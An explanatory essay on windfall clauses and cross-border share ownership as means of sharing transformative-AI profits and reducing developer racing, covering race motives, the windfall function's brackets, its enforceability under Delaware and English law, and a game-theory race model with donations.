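# Windfall clauses and broad share ownership as ways to share AI gains and reduce racing

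## Why developers race, and what a share of the money is meant to change

A windfall clause is a binding promise by an AI developer to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Under broad share ownership, people, funds and governments around the world buy stakes in the companies that build the most advanced AI, and collect the gains as owners. Both ideas respond to the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did, and to the worry that a small group of shareholders in one or two countries would keep most of the proceeds. Some supporters also hope that developers and governments would feel less need to build transformative AI first if they were sure of a share no matter who built it.

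That hope matters because racing can weaken safety work. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, expect competing developers to invest less in safety research, resist delays for installing and testing control methods, and forgo control methods that use up computing power or reduce performance. A developer that fears losing by a month will find a month of testing hard to justify, even if every developer would prefer that they all took a month to test.

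*Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of the chapter on collaboration in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), notes that a winner who destroys the world has won nothing. Even a ruthless competitor therefore has reason to keep some precautions, and the likely result is less safety than everyone wants rather than none. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who comments in the same document, doubts that safety and capability trade off so cleanly, since customers may reward careful firms. That helps only to the extent that customers can see the most important dangers, and it is far from obvious that they can see the danger of losing control of an AI system.

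Leaders of AI companies now describe the pressure to race themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that commercial pressure can push developers into a "race to the bottom" that makes AI more dangerous. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, said that he too saw a need to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Neither man admitted to a specific case of cutting corners, but a company that could slow down alone without losing much would not need an agreement with its competitors.

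### Four reasons to race

A race motive is any reason a developer or state has to reach advanced AI before others, even if that means accepting less safety. There are at least four such motives, and addressing one may not weaken the others.

Wealth is the plainest motive for racing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of companies in an outright race for market share and investors' cash. He notes that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, boasts of a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion (roughly, all the revenue it could compete for). Quartz reported that Amodei himself, in an earlier essay, called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". Governments have a similar motive. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020), the policy researcher Cullen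 O'Keefe spoke of countries that fear they will see no appreciable benefit from AI and will lose industries they already have. A government in that position wants its own AI company for the jobs, exports and taxes, much as it might want a car industry.

Even a competitor who is already rich has reason to want control over what happens next. Bostrom and colleagues argue that in some scenarios the first developer of superintelligence (AI that greatly outstrips human abilities) gains so large an advantage that it alone determines the future. For a company, a modest form of control would be choosing which products to build, whom to sell them to and which uses to forbid. For a state, it would be setting the rules for the leading developer, which is much easier if that developer is on its own territory. President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to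 Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

A government that does not want to direct anyone else's future may still race for security, so that it does not end up at the mercy of one that does. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, explains that general-purpose AI could help with military planning, drones, weapons research and cyber operations, and that very fast economic growth in one country could by itself open a military gap. China might therefore keep its own projects going even if it held large stakes in American AI companies and trusted Washington to respect them. On the American side, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he backs restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China. Companies have similar fears on a smaller scale. A laboratory in third place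 may worry that its government will pick a champion, cut the others off from chips and let the champion buy them up. Bostrom lists all of these among the ways governments could help a single company gain a big lead.

Lastly, a competitor may race because it wants its own values to prevail. Amodei's account of Anthropic is an example. He argues that leaving the technology unbuilt may put it in the hands of authoritarian powers and that building it too fast is reckless, so a careful company should build it and show that care can be profitable. In an earlier essay, according to Semafor's summary, he argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, which might use AI for repression, but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Officials in an autocracy presumably make a similar argument about outpacing democracies.

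In practice, developers race for a mix of motives, and outsiders have trouble telling them apart. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but adds that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. A firm that stands to earn a fortune by winning can always say it races on principle, and that may be true. Mixed motives are a practical problem because a competitor with four reasons to race may keep racing after someone has dealt with one of them.

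### Income, votes and the AI's goals

The owners of an AI project can share three different things with outsiders: its income, voting control over the company, and influence on the value target, the goals or values the developers build the AI to serve.

Companies can easily separate income from votes. Bostrom's investment model allows several classes of share, each with a claim on profit but with different voting power (his illustrative numbers are one, ten and a thousand votes). If foreign investors hold 100 one-vote shares, the founders hold the other 10 shares, with a thousand votes each, and every share pays the same dividend, the investors collect about 91% of the profit but cast about 1% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both income and votes to be spread widely, but he also suggests that companies could sell one-vote shares to anyone in the world and reserve shares with more votes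 for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

Share ownership influences the AI's goals even less directly. Shareholders elect a board, the board supervises the managers, and the managers decide what to train the AI to do. An investor with 5% of the votes does not get to set 5% of the AI's goals, because a majority can outvote that investor on every question. A state could in principle receive large dividends from an AI system whose goals it detests. Conversely, developers could write a rival's interests into the AI's goals without paying the rival anything, which some writers prefer to sharing money.

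Dividends most directly address the wish for wealth, votes the wish for control, and the value target the wish to see one's own values prevail. None of the three addresses the wish for security well. A shareholder's vote gives some say over which products the company sells, but it gives no protection if the host government forbids the company to sell its best systems abroad. Bostrom proposes adding other instruments where states can agree on them, such as arms control agreements and non-aggression pacts.

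### How a pledge differs from a shareholding

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that firms agreeing to the clause give the money to a distributor, an organisation that holds the contract with the firm and passes the donations on for the benefit of humanity at large. A competing laboratory receives nothing, and a competing government receives nothing directly, though its citizens may be among the people the distributor helps.

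The donations also come late, because they become large only after a windfall, defined roughly as annual profit of about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06% of gross world product. Until a windfall occurs, the eventual beneficiaries have little more than an expectation of future donations. They own nothing they can sell and have no vote in the company. If the firm defaults, the distributor, rather than the beneficiaries, has a contract to enforce.

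Shareholders pay up front and immediately own a claim on profits, usually a vote, and an asset they can sell if the price rises. Bostrom thinks it matters a good deal that these benefits are easy to see. If AI did create astronomical wealth, a little charity from one generous winner might satisfy most people's material wants, but that prospect would reassure few governments before the wealth arrived, whereas they could see a rising share price. The drawback is that shares cost money. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, though governments, charities or funds could buy shares on their behalf.

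A hypothetical example shows why it matters who receives the money. Two laboratories compete for a prize of 100, and the loser gets nothing. One of them could skip a round of safety tests to raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points. The shortcut is worth 10 on average to that laboratory's owners, not counting any harm the tests would have prevented.

- If both laboratories have promised to donate 30 of any prize to charity, the winner keeps 70, the loser still gets nothing, and the shortcut is worth 7.
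- If the owners of each laboratory hold 30% of the other, the winning side keeps 70, the losing side collects 30, and the shortcut is worth 4.

The donation helps a little because the winner keeps less, but the cross-holding helps more because the loser now receives part of the winner's profits. Formal models of the race also include the risk of disaster and how much the loser minds the other side winning. O'Keefe and colleagues do not aim to weaken a signatory's incentive to make a profit. They want signatories always to gain from earning more and to stay competitive with firms that have not signed. If their clause calms a race, it will have to do so mostly by reassuring everyone else.

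### From a principle to an investment model

The windfall clause takes its name and moral premise from Bostrom's 2014 book. His "common good principle" holds that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The principle covers both the benefits of superintelligence and the values it should serve, whereas the windfall clause covers only money. *Superintelligence 28* also says he raised the matter early because parties can agree more easily before they know which of them will gain most from cooperating. But at that stage hardly anyone thinks the matter important, so a statement of principle may be the most anyone can get.

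In 2018 Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn developed the principle into policy arguments. They argued that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence, so fairness requires that she also receive a share of the benefit. They also argued that most parties would do well to agree now on something like mutual insurance, because nobody knows who will build the technology and, for most people, each extra dollar matters less than the last. They extended this argument to power, since most people would rather be certain of running their own life than take a 10% chance of running ten lives and a 90% chance of running none.

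Finally, they argue that generosity could become very cheap. Paying everyone alive in 2018 $40,000 a year would take 5% of world output if output grew to about $6 quadrillion, some 50 to 75 times its level at the time. They conclude that in such a world it matters most that the winners give something, since even a tiny fraction would provide a lot.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that people's wants run out. *Superintelligence 28* raises the possibility that they may not, if money can one day buy extra years of life. Growth also cannot satisfy two parties who each want to have more than the other, and Bostrom himself acknowledges in a later paper that many actors have such positional wants.

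O'Keefe recalls that colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea of a windfall clause but were unsure whether company directors, who must act in the company's interests, could lawfully promise to give so much away. He began the legal research as an intern in the summer of 2018 and concluded that they could. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a short paper, came next, followed by the full report in 2020.

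Racing is a minor topic in this work. The 2020 report lists four public reasons for a clause: lost jobs, concentrated wealth, a turbulent transition and the need for better norms among developers. The short paper adds, in a passage on taxation, that sharing the benefits across borders could reduce adversarial competition between countries. In the podcast, O'Keefe offered the "hypothesis" that credible promises made in advance would make people and countries less inclined to destabilising acts. None of this is evidence that a pledge slows a race, and O'Keefe did not claim it was.

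Bostrom's 2025 investment model gives rivalry a larger role. He proposes that companies build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's) and that investors everywhere, including those in rival states, be allowed to buy shares, giving them a part in "both profits and control". He writes that such a stake is certainly not enough at present to make America's rivals abandon their own projects, but that it might reduce the urgency or scale of those projects at the margin.

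### Three tests

Whether a given pledge, share or fund could weaken anyone's motive to race comes down to three questions.

1. Does the share reach the rival? The people who decide whether to race are executives, large investors and heads of government. A gift to the world's poor may be admirable and still leave every one of them exactly as keen to win.
2. Will the winner honour it? This is a commitment problem: a bargain would benefit both sides, but one of them will later be able to break it and gain by doing so. One reader who commented on *Superintelligence 28* expected everyone to support the common good principle until somebody pulled ahead, and nobody in the lead to share with competitors afterwards. Governments add a danger of their own, because the state that hosts the winning company can tax away or seize what foreign shareholders thought they owned.
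3. Does it answer the reason that rival has to race? An investor who wants a return may be content with a dividend. A defence minister who fears a hostile army with better AI will not be, however reliable the payments.

An arrangement that fails any one of these will do little to reduce racing, though it may do good in other ways. Passing is a matter of degree, because a share can help other considerations outweigh a motive without removing it. In his most hopeful case, Bostrom suggests that the prospect of gains from someone else's success could conceivably tip even a great power towards stepping back, if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe for everyone.

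## The Windfall Clause: what a firm would owe and whether it would bind

O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their 2020 report to turn a general promise to share AI profits into a contract that a court could enforce. The core of the contract is the Windfall Function, which sets how much a signatory owes at each level of profit. They offer their function as a sketch for others to improve and expect the best version might look quite different, but their sketch is precise enough to calculate what a firm would owe.

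### What a signatory would owe

The schedule works like an income tax with brackets. Each year a neutral body such as the World Bank estimates gross world product, the firm reports its profit before tax, and the firm donates a larger share of each successive slice of that profit. The dollar amounts below assume a gross world product of $120 trillion, roughly the present level.

| Annual pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product | Rate on that slice | The slice in dollars | Total owed at the top of the slice |
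|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | the first $120 billion | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | about $2.2 trillion |
| above 10% | 50% | everything above $12 trillion | no upper limit |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a firm with profits equal to 2% of gross world product. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% on the next 0.9% (0.009% of gross world product), and 20% on the remaining 1% (0.2%). The total is 0.209% of gross world product, or about a tenth of the firm's profit. That share rises slowly as profits grow, reaching about 18% for a firm with profits equal to 10% of gross world product.

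Only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, would have owed anything in 2018. It earned about $111 billion, or 0.129% of gross world product, and would have owed roughly $250 million. Given the current size of the world economy, a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of annual pre-tax profit. OpenAI and Anthropic earn far less than that, so they would owe nothing. Nvidia and Alphabet are profitable enough for the 1% rate to apply, but a company with $200 billion in pre-tax profit would owe only $800 million, or 0.4% of its profit. To reach the 20% rate, any of the four would have to earn more than $1.2 trillion in a year, over ten times what Aramco earned in 2018.

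The small payments below the windfall level get the firm used to paying and give the distributor practice while little is at stake. A judge can also treat them as evidence that the firm took its promise seriously. The 1% rate is about what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. The 20% rate is slightly below the American federal corporate tax rate, so a firm with a windfall would in effect start paying a second corporate tax. Because the total owed rises smoothly, a firm never loses money by earning more.

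*The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a signatory that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is forecast to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). That firm would owe $488 billion for the year, more than all Americans gave to charity in 2018.

### Paying in shares instead of cash

A clause could base the donation on something other than yearly profit. It could use the firm's market value, which managers would find hard to lower without upsetting shareholders, although the firm might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. It could limit the total each share can earn, much as OpenAI's profit cap did for its early investors. It could also require less from a firm with better prospects, since the same promise costs that firm more on average.

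The firm could instead pay by creating new shares for a charity once its profit or market value passed a threshold. The charity would then receive part of the future profits that would otherwise go to existing shareholders. Alternatively, the charity could hold convertible bonds from the start and turn them into shares only after a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend shares without votes, because Delaware law puts extra duties on directors who hand over control of a company. Even this version of the clause would therefore share income without changing who controls the AI.

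Paying in shares might also make it easier for laboratories that sign the clause to raise money. Investors choosing between two laboratories will prefer the one that has not promised away its largest profits. If the more careful laboratories are the ones that sign, the clause could help a careless competitor win. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern and tentatively suggest paying the charity in shares and selling new investors shares that rank ahead of the charity's.

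Larks, who had spent five years as an equity analyst, doubted that this could work. In a comment on *FHI Report*, an online summary of the proposal, Larks pointed out that a firm can easily swap one form of payment for the other. A firm that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling new shares, and a firm that owes shares can buy the same number back with cash. Ranking ahead of the charity in a bankruptcy is also worth little, since a bankrupt firm has no windfall to share.

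Exempting all shares sold after signing would satisfy new investors but severely weaken the promise. Three founders could sign, then sell exempt shares in successive funding rounds and pay staff with them until the clause covered only about 1% of the company. O'Keefe replied that later advice favoured creating a special class of very junior, low-value shares on the day of signing and holding them in trust. If well drafted, this arrangement would be harder to dilute away. But investors would still pay less for the company because someone else would own part of its gains in the best outcomes.

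Larks also objected that the clause would discourage useful investment. A project that returns 20% before tax would return only 5% after a 25% tax and a 50% donation, which is less than most companies pay for their capital. But the 50% rate applies only to a firm that earns more than a tenth of world output. At the 20% rate, the same project would return 11%. O'Keefe conceded that the clause would reduce innovation somewhat and that the 2020 report had not adequately addressed the economics, but he thought the benefits probably outweighed the loss.

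### Who would hand out the money

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would distribute the donations and by what rule, though they sketch three possible bodies. They want the distributor to do as much good as possible per dollar, resist corruption, give ordinary people some voice and remain acceptable to the firms, and they admit that these aims conflict.

- A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to award grants. Several managers might have to approve each grant, and the fund could bar them from approving grants that mainly help their own country. Its charter could also give an outside party the right to sue managers who misuse the money.
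- A Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary. It could also use its money to buy the company, which would return some of the donation to investors.
- An AI for Good Fund would pay specialist teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, under a board that might include governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives.

If ten billion people shared $488 billion equally, each would receive about $49 a year. That would help the poorest, but it would not replace anyone's lost wages. A grant-making fund could do more good by concentrating the money, but doing so could leave most countries with nothing.

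How the fund is divided among countries also matters for racing. In a footnote, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the fund politically acceptable by guaranteeing each country a yearly amount for local projects, perhaps in proportion to population. If shares followed population, a country with a sixth of the world's people could expect about $81 billion a year. That would be significant even to a great power, though the fund would still choose the projects.

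The firm's managers may also want a say in the spending, and O'Keefe and colleagues list some influence over it as one way to persuade firms to sign. That influence is open to an objection Larks raised in 2023. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the signatory's managers would benefit most, gaining more effective wealth and power than ordinary corporate governance would allow. A chief executive who expects to direct trillions of dollars in charity has more reason to win the race. An independent distributor would largely remove the problem, and all three sketches provide one. The objection is much stronger against a looser pledge that lets the firm choose which causes to fund.

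### Why a firm might sign

Signing is voluntary, so firms need a reason to do it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect it to earn them goodwill from customers and, probably more valuable, from staff. Capable AI researchers are scarce, and some have protested against their employers' military and immigration contracts. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study by Karine Nyborg and Tao Zhang, which found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than firms with a poor one. A pledge about profits decades away seems unlikely to save a laboratory nearly that much, but even a small advantage in hiring could be worth having.

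The pledge might also protect the firm from a government that wants to seize the company or its profits. People who expect a share of the windfall would have a reason to oppose the seizure, and other countries would object if the host state nationalised a company that had promised to pay the whole world.

The most interesting precedent cited is Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo. It made so much money selling uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that it feared its profits would lead to criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare in the colony, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

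The episode is good evidence that a company will pay to protect its owners' property. But Union Minière had promised nothing and already had the money when it made its offer, so the episode is no evidence that a company will keep an expensive promise.

Governments could instead tax the windfall, which would be simpler, and in their conference paper O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better overall. They defend the clause because it needs the consent of a few firms rather than a political majority, and because it can send money abroad, whereas a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it. The clause cannot stop a government from also taxing the same profits. They suggest that a well-designed global tax should replace the donation and that an independent body should decide when a tax qualifies.

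### The legal case and the price of signing

Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where directors may give company money to charity only if they believe it serves the company. Courts there usually defer to directors who make honest, informed decisions, and they accept goodwill as a benefit. But they require gifts to be reasonable, and they use as a guide the federal rule that lets a company deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income. A signatory with profits above roughly 2% of gross world product would owe more than that share.

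O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare the promise to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at about $100 million earlier that year, gave its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The options were worth little when Facebook granted them, even though the eventual sum looks absurd as pay for running a small company. By the same reasoning, a promise to give away billions can be reasonable if the firm will probably never have to keep it.

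"The Windfall Clause" estimates the cost to a firm in 2019 that has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year for ever. Money in the future is worth less than money now, so the paper reduces each payment by 10% for every year of waiting, which makes all the payments together worth about $64.9 billion in 2019. Since the firm has only a 1% chance of owing them, its expected cost is $649 million.

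For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, gave away $414 million (all these figures are in 2010 dollars). This comparison overstates the clause's relative cost, because Gilead's figure covers one year and the $649 million covers every payment the firm would ever make. A more usual way of discounting at 10%, dividing by 1.1 for each year instead of multiplying by 0.9, would give a little over $1 billion, and the argument would still easily hold.

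It would not hold if the odds were much higher. As an illustration, if a firm had a 20% chance of a windfall and payments would start in ten years, the expected cost of signing would be about $340 billion, assuming the same payments of $488 billion a year and the same discounting as before. That is more than 500 times the original figure, because the better odds multiply it by 20 and the shorter wait multiplies it by about 26. With a 2% chance and the same ten-year wait, the expected cost would still be about $34 billion.

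Signing therefore has a low expected cost only for a firm that is unlikely to have a windfall soon. Directors who expected to give up $340 billion would need to show much larger benefits than employee morale and good publicity to prove that they were acting in the company's interest. They might argue that the alternative was confiscation, but they would have to persuade a court that the threat was real. A likely windfall also weakens the argument that a clause hardly affects a firm's incentives today because windfall profits make up so little of its present value.

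The low estimate also suggests that the clause would do little to calm a race. If the promise costs the firm $649 million, then with the same odds and discounting it is worth $649 million to everyone else, or about eight cents a person. No government would change its plans for that amount. A promise worth $340 billion might interest a government, but directors would hesitate to make it.

O'Keefe and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the public should not discount the future as steeply as shareholders do. A lasting concentration of wealth and power would be about as bad if it began in 2060 as if it began next year. This gives a philanthropist a fair reason to value the clause at more than its price, but a rival government deciding next year's budget is less likely to reason that way.

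The 2020 Windfall Clause report warned that time was limited, since a firm would become less willing to sign once it had a clear prospect of a windfall. OpenAI helped fund the research, and O'Keefe worked there by the time the report appeared. Still, no large AI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause.

### Whether a court would enforce it

American courts often refuse to enforce a bare promise to make a gift, so a firm that signed the clause and then earned the profits might not be bound to pay. In an appendix, O'Keefe and colleagues give two reasons why the clause would still bind the firm. First, the distributor could promise something in return, such as publicising the firm's generosity, which would make the clause an ordinary contract. Second, American courts treat promises to charities more favourably than promises of other gifts. California and New York still require that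 someone acted because of the promise, but O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up the distributor would meet this requirement.

A shareholder might then ask a Delaware court to stop the payment. The Windfall Clause report argues that the court would probably refuse, because stopping the payment would harm a recipient that had done nothing wrong. Its main example is the sale of El Paso, an energy company, to a competitor, Kinder Morgan. The judge thought the shareholders who objected would probably win their case, but he declined to rewrite the terms of the sale because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to the new ones. The report also cites a case that went the other way. When the cosmetics company Revlon was up for sale, the court blocked a friendly bidder's contractual rights after that bidder had helped to shut out a competing offer. The distributor that receives the windfall payment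 should therefore keep its right to the money as long as it behaves properly.

Delay would also count against the shareholder. The usual limit for such a claim is three years from the day the directors sign, and in an earlier Delaware case the court held that carrying out a contract does not restart that period. If directors signed when a windfall looked remote, shareholders could not easily challenge the decision once a windfall looked likely.

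All of this concerns American law, and nobody has tested it on a contract like this one. O'Keefe and colleagues also looked at China, where company law tells firms to "bear social responsibilities". That provision is aspirational and courts do not enforce it, though none of the team was an expert in Chinese law.

### Ways to avoid paying

A signatory's lawyers would have more promising options than a direct challenge. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss three and reply to each.

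A firm might try to avoid paying by moving profits to another company in the same group, as multinational companies already do to reduce their taxes. To counter this, the clause can bind the parent company and count the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it earns them. American companies could postpone tax on foreign profits by leaving them abroad, but the clause need not include such an exception.

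A firm might try to avoid the clause by paying its profits out as dividends first. Company law allows dividends only from what is left after the firm's debts, and a legally binding donation is a debt. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that this protection fails if the clause is only a statement of intent.

Suppose a firm that has signed the clause sells its AI to one that has not. If the AI is worth $3 trillion and the clause would take $2 trillion, shareholders would keep $1 trillion. The sale price counts as profit, so the clause takes its share of that too. Shareholders therefore lose if the firm sells for less than $3 trillion, and the charity loses nothing if the firm sells for more.

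The reply about sales assumes that the clause would apply the same rate to the sale price as to the profits, but the rate depends on how much the firm earns in a single year. A firm that sold early, while buyers still doubted the technology, might receive a few hundred billion dollars and pay only the 1% rate. The AI would be worth more to a buyer not bound by the clause than to the signatory's shareholders, so both would gain from the sale.

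Breaking up the company would also exploit the brackets. In the 2060 example, one firm with $5 trillion in profit owes $488 billion. If its shareholders split it into five independent companies that each earned $1 trillion, the five would owe about $37 billion in total, because none would reach the 20% rate. To prevent this, a clause would have to keep applying to the technology and the shareholders through every later sale and split, and its drafters would have to write it before knowing what the company would look like.

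*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, written by a law student, examines what would happen under English law if a firm breached the clause. English courts normally order compensation, but not for losses they consider remote speculation. If a laboratory sold its unfinished system to an outsider, the windfall's distributor would have to prove that the system was likely to produce a windfall, using technical records that the laboratory controlled. A judge might consider the claim fanciful until shortly before the windfall occurred. The court also would not undo the sale if the buyer had paid a fair price in good faith.

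Breaking the contract may then be more profitable than honoring it. The firm can pay $488 billion, or it can refuse and risk a court making it pay. If it puts that risk at 40%, refusing costs it about $195 billion on average, plus legal fees.

The student suggests letting a panel of AI experts set the compensation, and stating in the contract that neither side regards a windfall as remote speculation. But the firm would try to fill the panel with sceptics, and the student thinks an English court would more likely than not strike out the statement as a penalty. Paying in a special class of shares looks better, because English courts regard some shares as irreplaceable and are more willing to order a firm to hand them over.

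These criticisms apply mainly to a firm that breaks its promise before the profits arrive. Once a company has reported $5 trillion in audited accounts, nobody needs an expert panel to work out what it owes. The student also said that a practising barrister should check the analysis. They had planned to study seven jurisdictions, including India, Singapore and Ireland, in *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, but shelved the project in 2023.

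### A signatory stronger than the courts

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, worried more about how much a firm could spend on finding a loophole than about any particular loophole. In a critique from 2020, later published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he imagined a company with annual profits of $11 trillion. It could rationally spend up to $10 trillion in one year to escape the clause, while the people who drafted it might have had $10 million. He could find no legal dispute nearly as lopsided. When McDonald's sued two penniless activists for libel in the 1990s, it outspent them by less than a thousand to one.

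Leike said that he had made up his numbers, and they are larger than the illustrative brackets imply. With gross world product at $120 trillion, his company would owe about $2 trillion under those brackets, so it would not pay more than that to escape the clause. Its budget could still be up to 200,000 times the drafters' budget. One reader replied that extra spending on a lawsuit soon stops helping, because the evidence and the judge matter more than adding lawyers to an already large team. That is probably right about a trial, but it is less reassuring about lobbying for a new law or about years of restructuring that never come before a judge.

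*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a game-theory paper, reports a more hopeful result. In its model, firms still want to belong to the clause after learning more about their competitors' abilities, so early pledges are credible. But those firms are still competing, whereas Leike's company has already won and no longer needs the goodwill that made the clause attractive.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider an even worse case, in which the firm that signed the clause bribes or threatens lawmakers, judges and witnesses. They propose choosing courts with broad jurisdiction and a good record, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor a stake in the firm and access to any AI that could help the firm in court. These measures would help against a firm that fights hard in court but obeys the final judgment. But a firm that can ignore the judgment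 can also ignore the duty to share its AI. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the rule of law depends on much more than the wording of a clause.

In practice, perhaps only the government of the country where such a company operates could enforce the contract against it, and that government would have its own uses for the money. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest setting up several trusts in different countries and cutting off any trust that a government captures. This would protect money the firm had already donated, but not profits the government took before the firm could donate them.

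## A race model in which the winner gives away part of the prize

Even a legally enforceable pledge reduces racing only if it changes how firms behave before one of them wins. With no signed clause to study, researchers have mostly relied on game theory. Later work on windfall clauses starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016.

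### The race without a clause

In the model, several firms compete to build transformative AI. Each has a capability, which stands for its talent, money and equipment, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.25, the world has a 25% chance of a working AI and a 75% chance of catastrophe, no matter how careful the other firms were.

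A firm gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the firm's enmity towards that rival, which covers everything the firm dislikes about losing, including the lost income, the rival's power and the rival's values. At e = 0 the firm does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as disaster.

Suppose all the firms know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next firm, the follower, by an amount D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. But the more slowly and carefully it works, the easier it is to overtake. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing a safety level just below s − D. It compares two payoffs:

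- by overtaking, it gets about s − D, because it now runs the riskier project itself;
- by staying behind, it gets (1 − e) × s.

The follower stays behind as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level s of D/e, or full safety if its lead D is at least the enmity e.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.8. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the follower could win with a safety just under 0.3, for a payoff of almost 0.3 instead of the 0.1 it would get by staying behind. If the leader chooses 0.25, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.05 to win, and its payoff would be no higher than the 0.05 it gets by staying behind. So the leader wins with a safety of 0.25, and there is a 75% chance of disaster. The leader's payoff is 0.25 and the follower's is 0.05. If the leader had won at full safety, it would have received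 1 and the follower 0.2, so both have something to gain from a deal.

The follower's temptation keeps the leader's safety low. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar temptation among human players, who chose unsafe development more often when they were behind.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose there are two firms with an enmity of 0.8, and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither firm knows either firm's capability, their formulas give a 37.5% risk of disaster. If both firms know both capabilities, the risk rises to about 59%, because firms that discover they are nearly level cut safety sharply. Adding firms usually increases the risk too.

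### Adding the donation

Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack added a windfall clause to this model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, under which the winner gives a share t of the prize to good causes. Because firms may value those causes less than their own profits, they also added a second kind of enmity, donation enmity (w). It measures how a firm regards money that goes to the causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as disaster).

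If the AI works, the winner keeps 1 − t and values the donation at t(1 − w). These add up to 1 − tw.

The loser values what the winner keeps at (1 − t)(1 − e) and, like the winner, values the donation at t(1 − w). These add up to 1 − tw − (1 − t)e.

The gap between winning and losing is therefore (1 − t)e. Without a clause, the gap was e and winning was worth 1. With a clause, winning is worth 1 − tw, so the gap as a fraction of the value of winning is

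e × (1 − t)/(1 − tw).

Firms behave exactly as they would in a race with this lower enmity and no clause. The leader's safety is D divided by the lower enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

If firms value the donations as highly as their own profits (w = 0), giving away half the prize halves the enmity. If the donations are worthless to them (w = 1), the factor equals 1 and the clause has no effect on safety, however much the winner gives. This is because a smaller prize reduces both a firm's reason to win and what it would lose in a disaster, and the two effects cancel out. The earlier example, in which a 30% donation cut the value of a shortcut from 10 to 7, left out the disaster, so it made donations seem to discourage shortcuts more than they do in this model.

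Here is the same race, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, under three different clauses.

| Share donated (t) | Donation enmity (w) | Winner's safety | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.225 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

When firms view the recipients favorably (w = 0.2), the leader can give away half the prize and still be better off, because it is much more likely to have a prize at all. With a 90% donation, the follower has so little reason to overtake that the leader can adopt full safety. The leader's best donation is about 79%, which gives it a payoff of about 0.84. This is the smallest donation that makes the race fully safe, so giving more would cost the leader money without adding safety.

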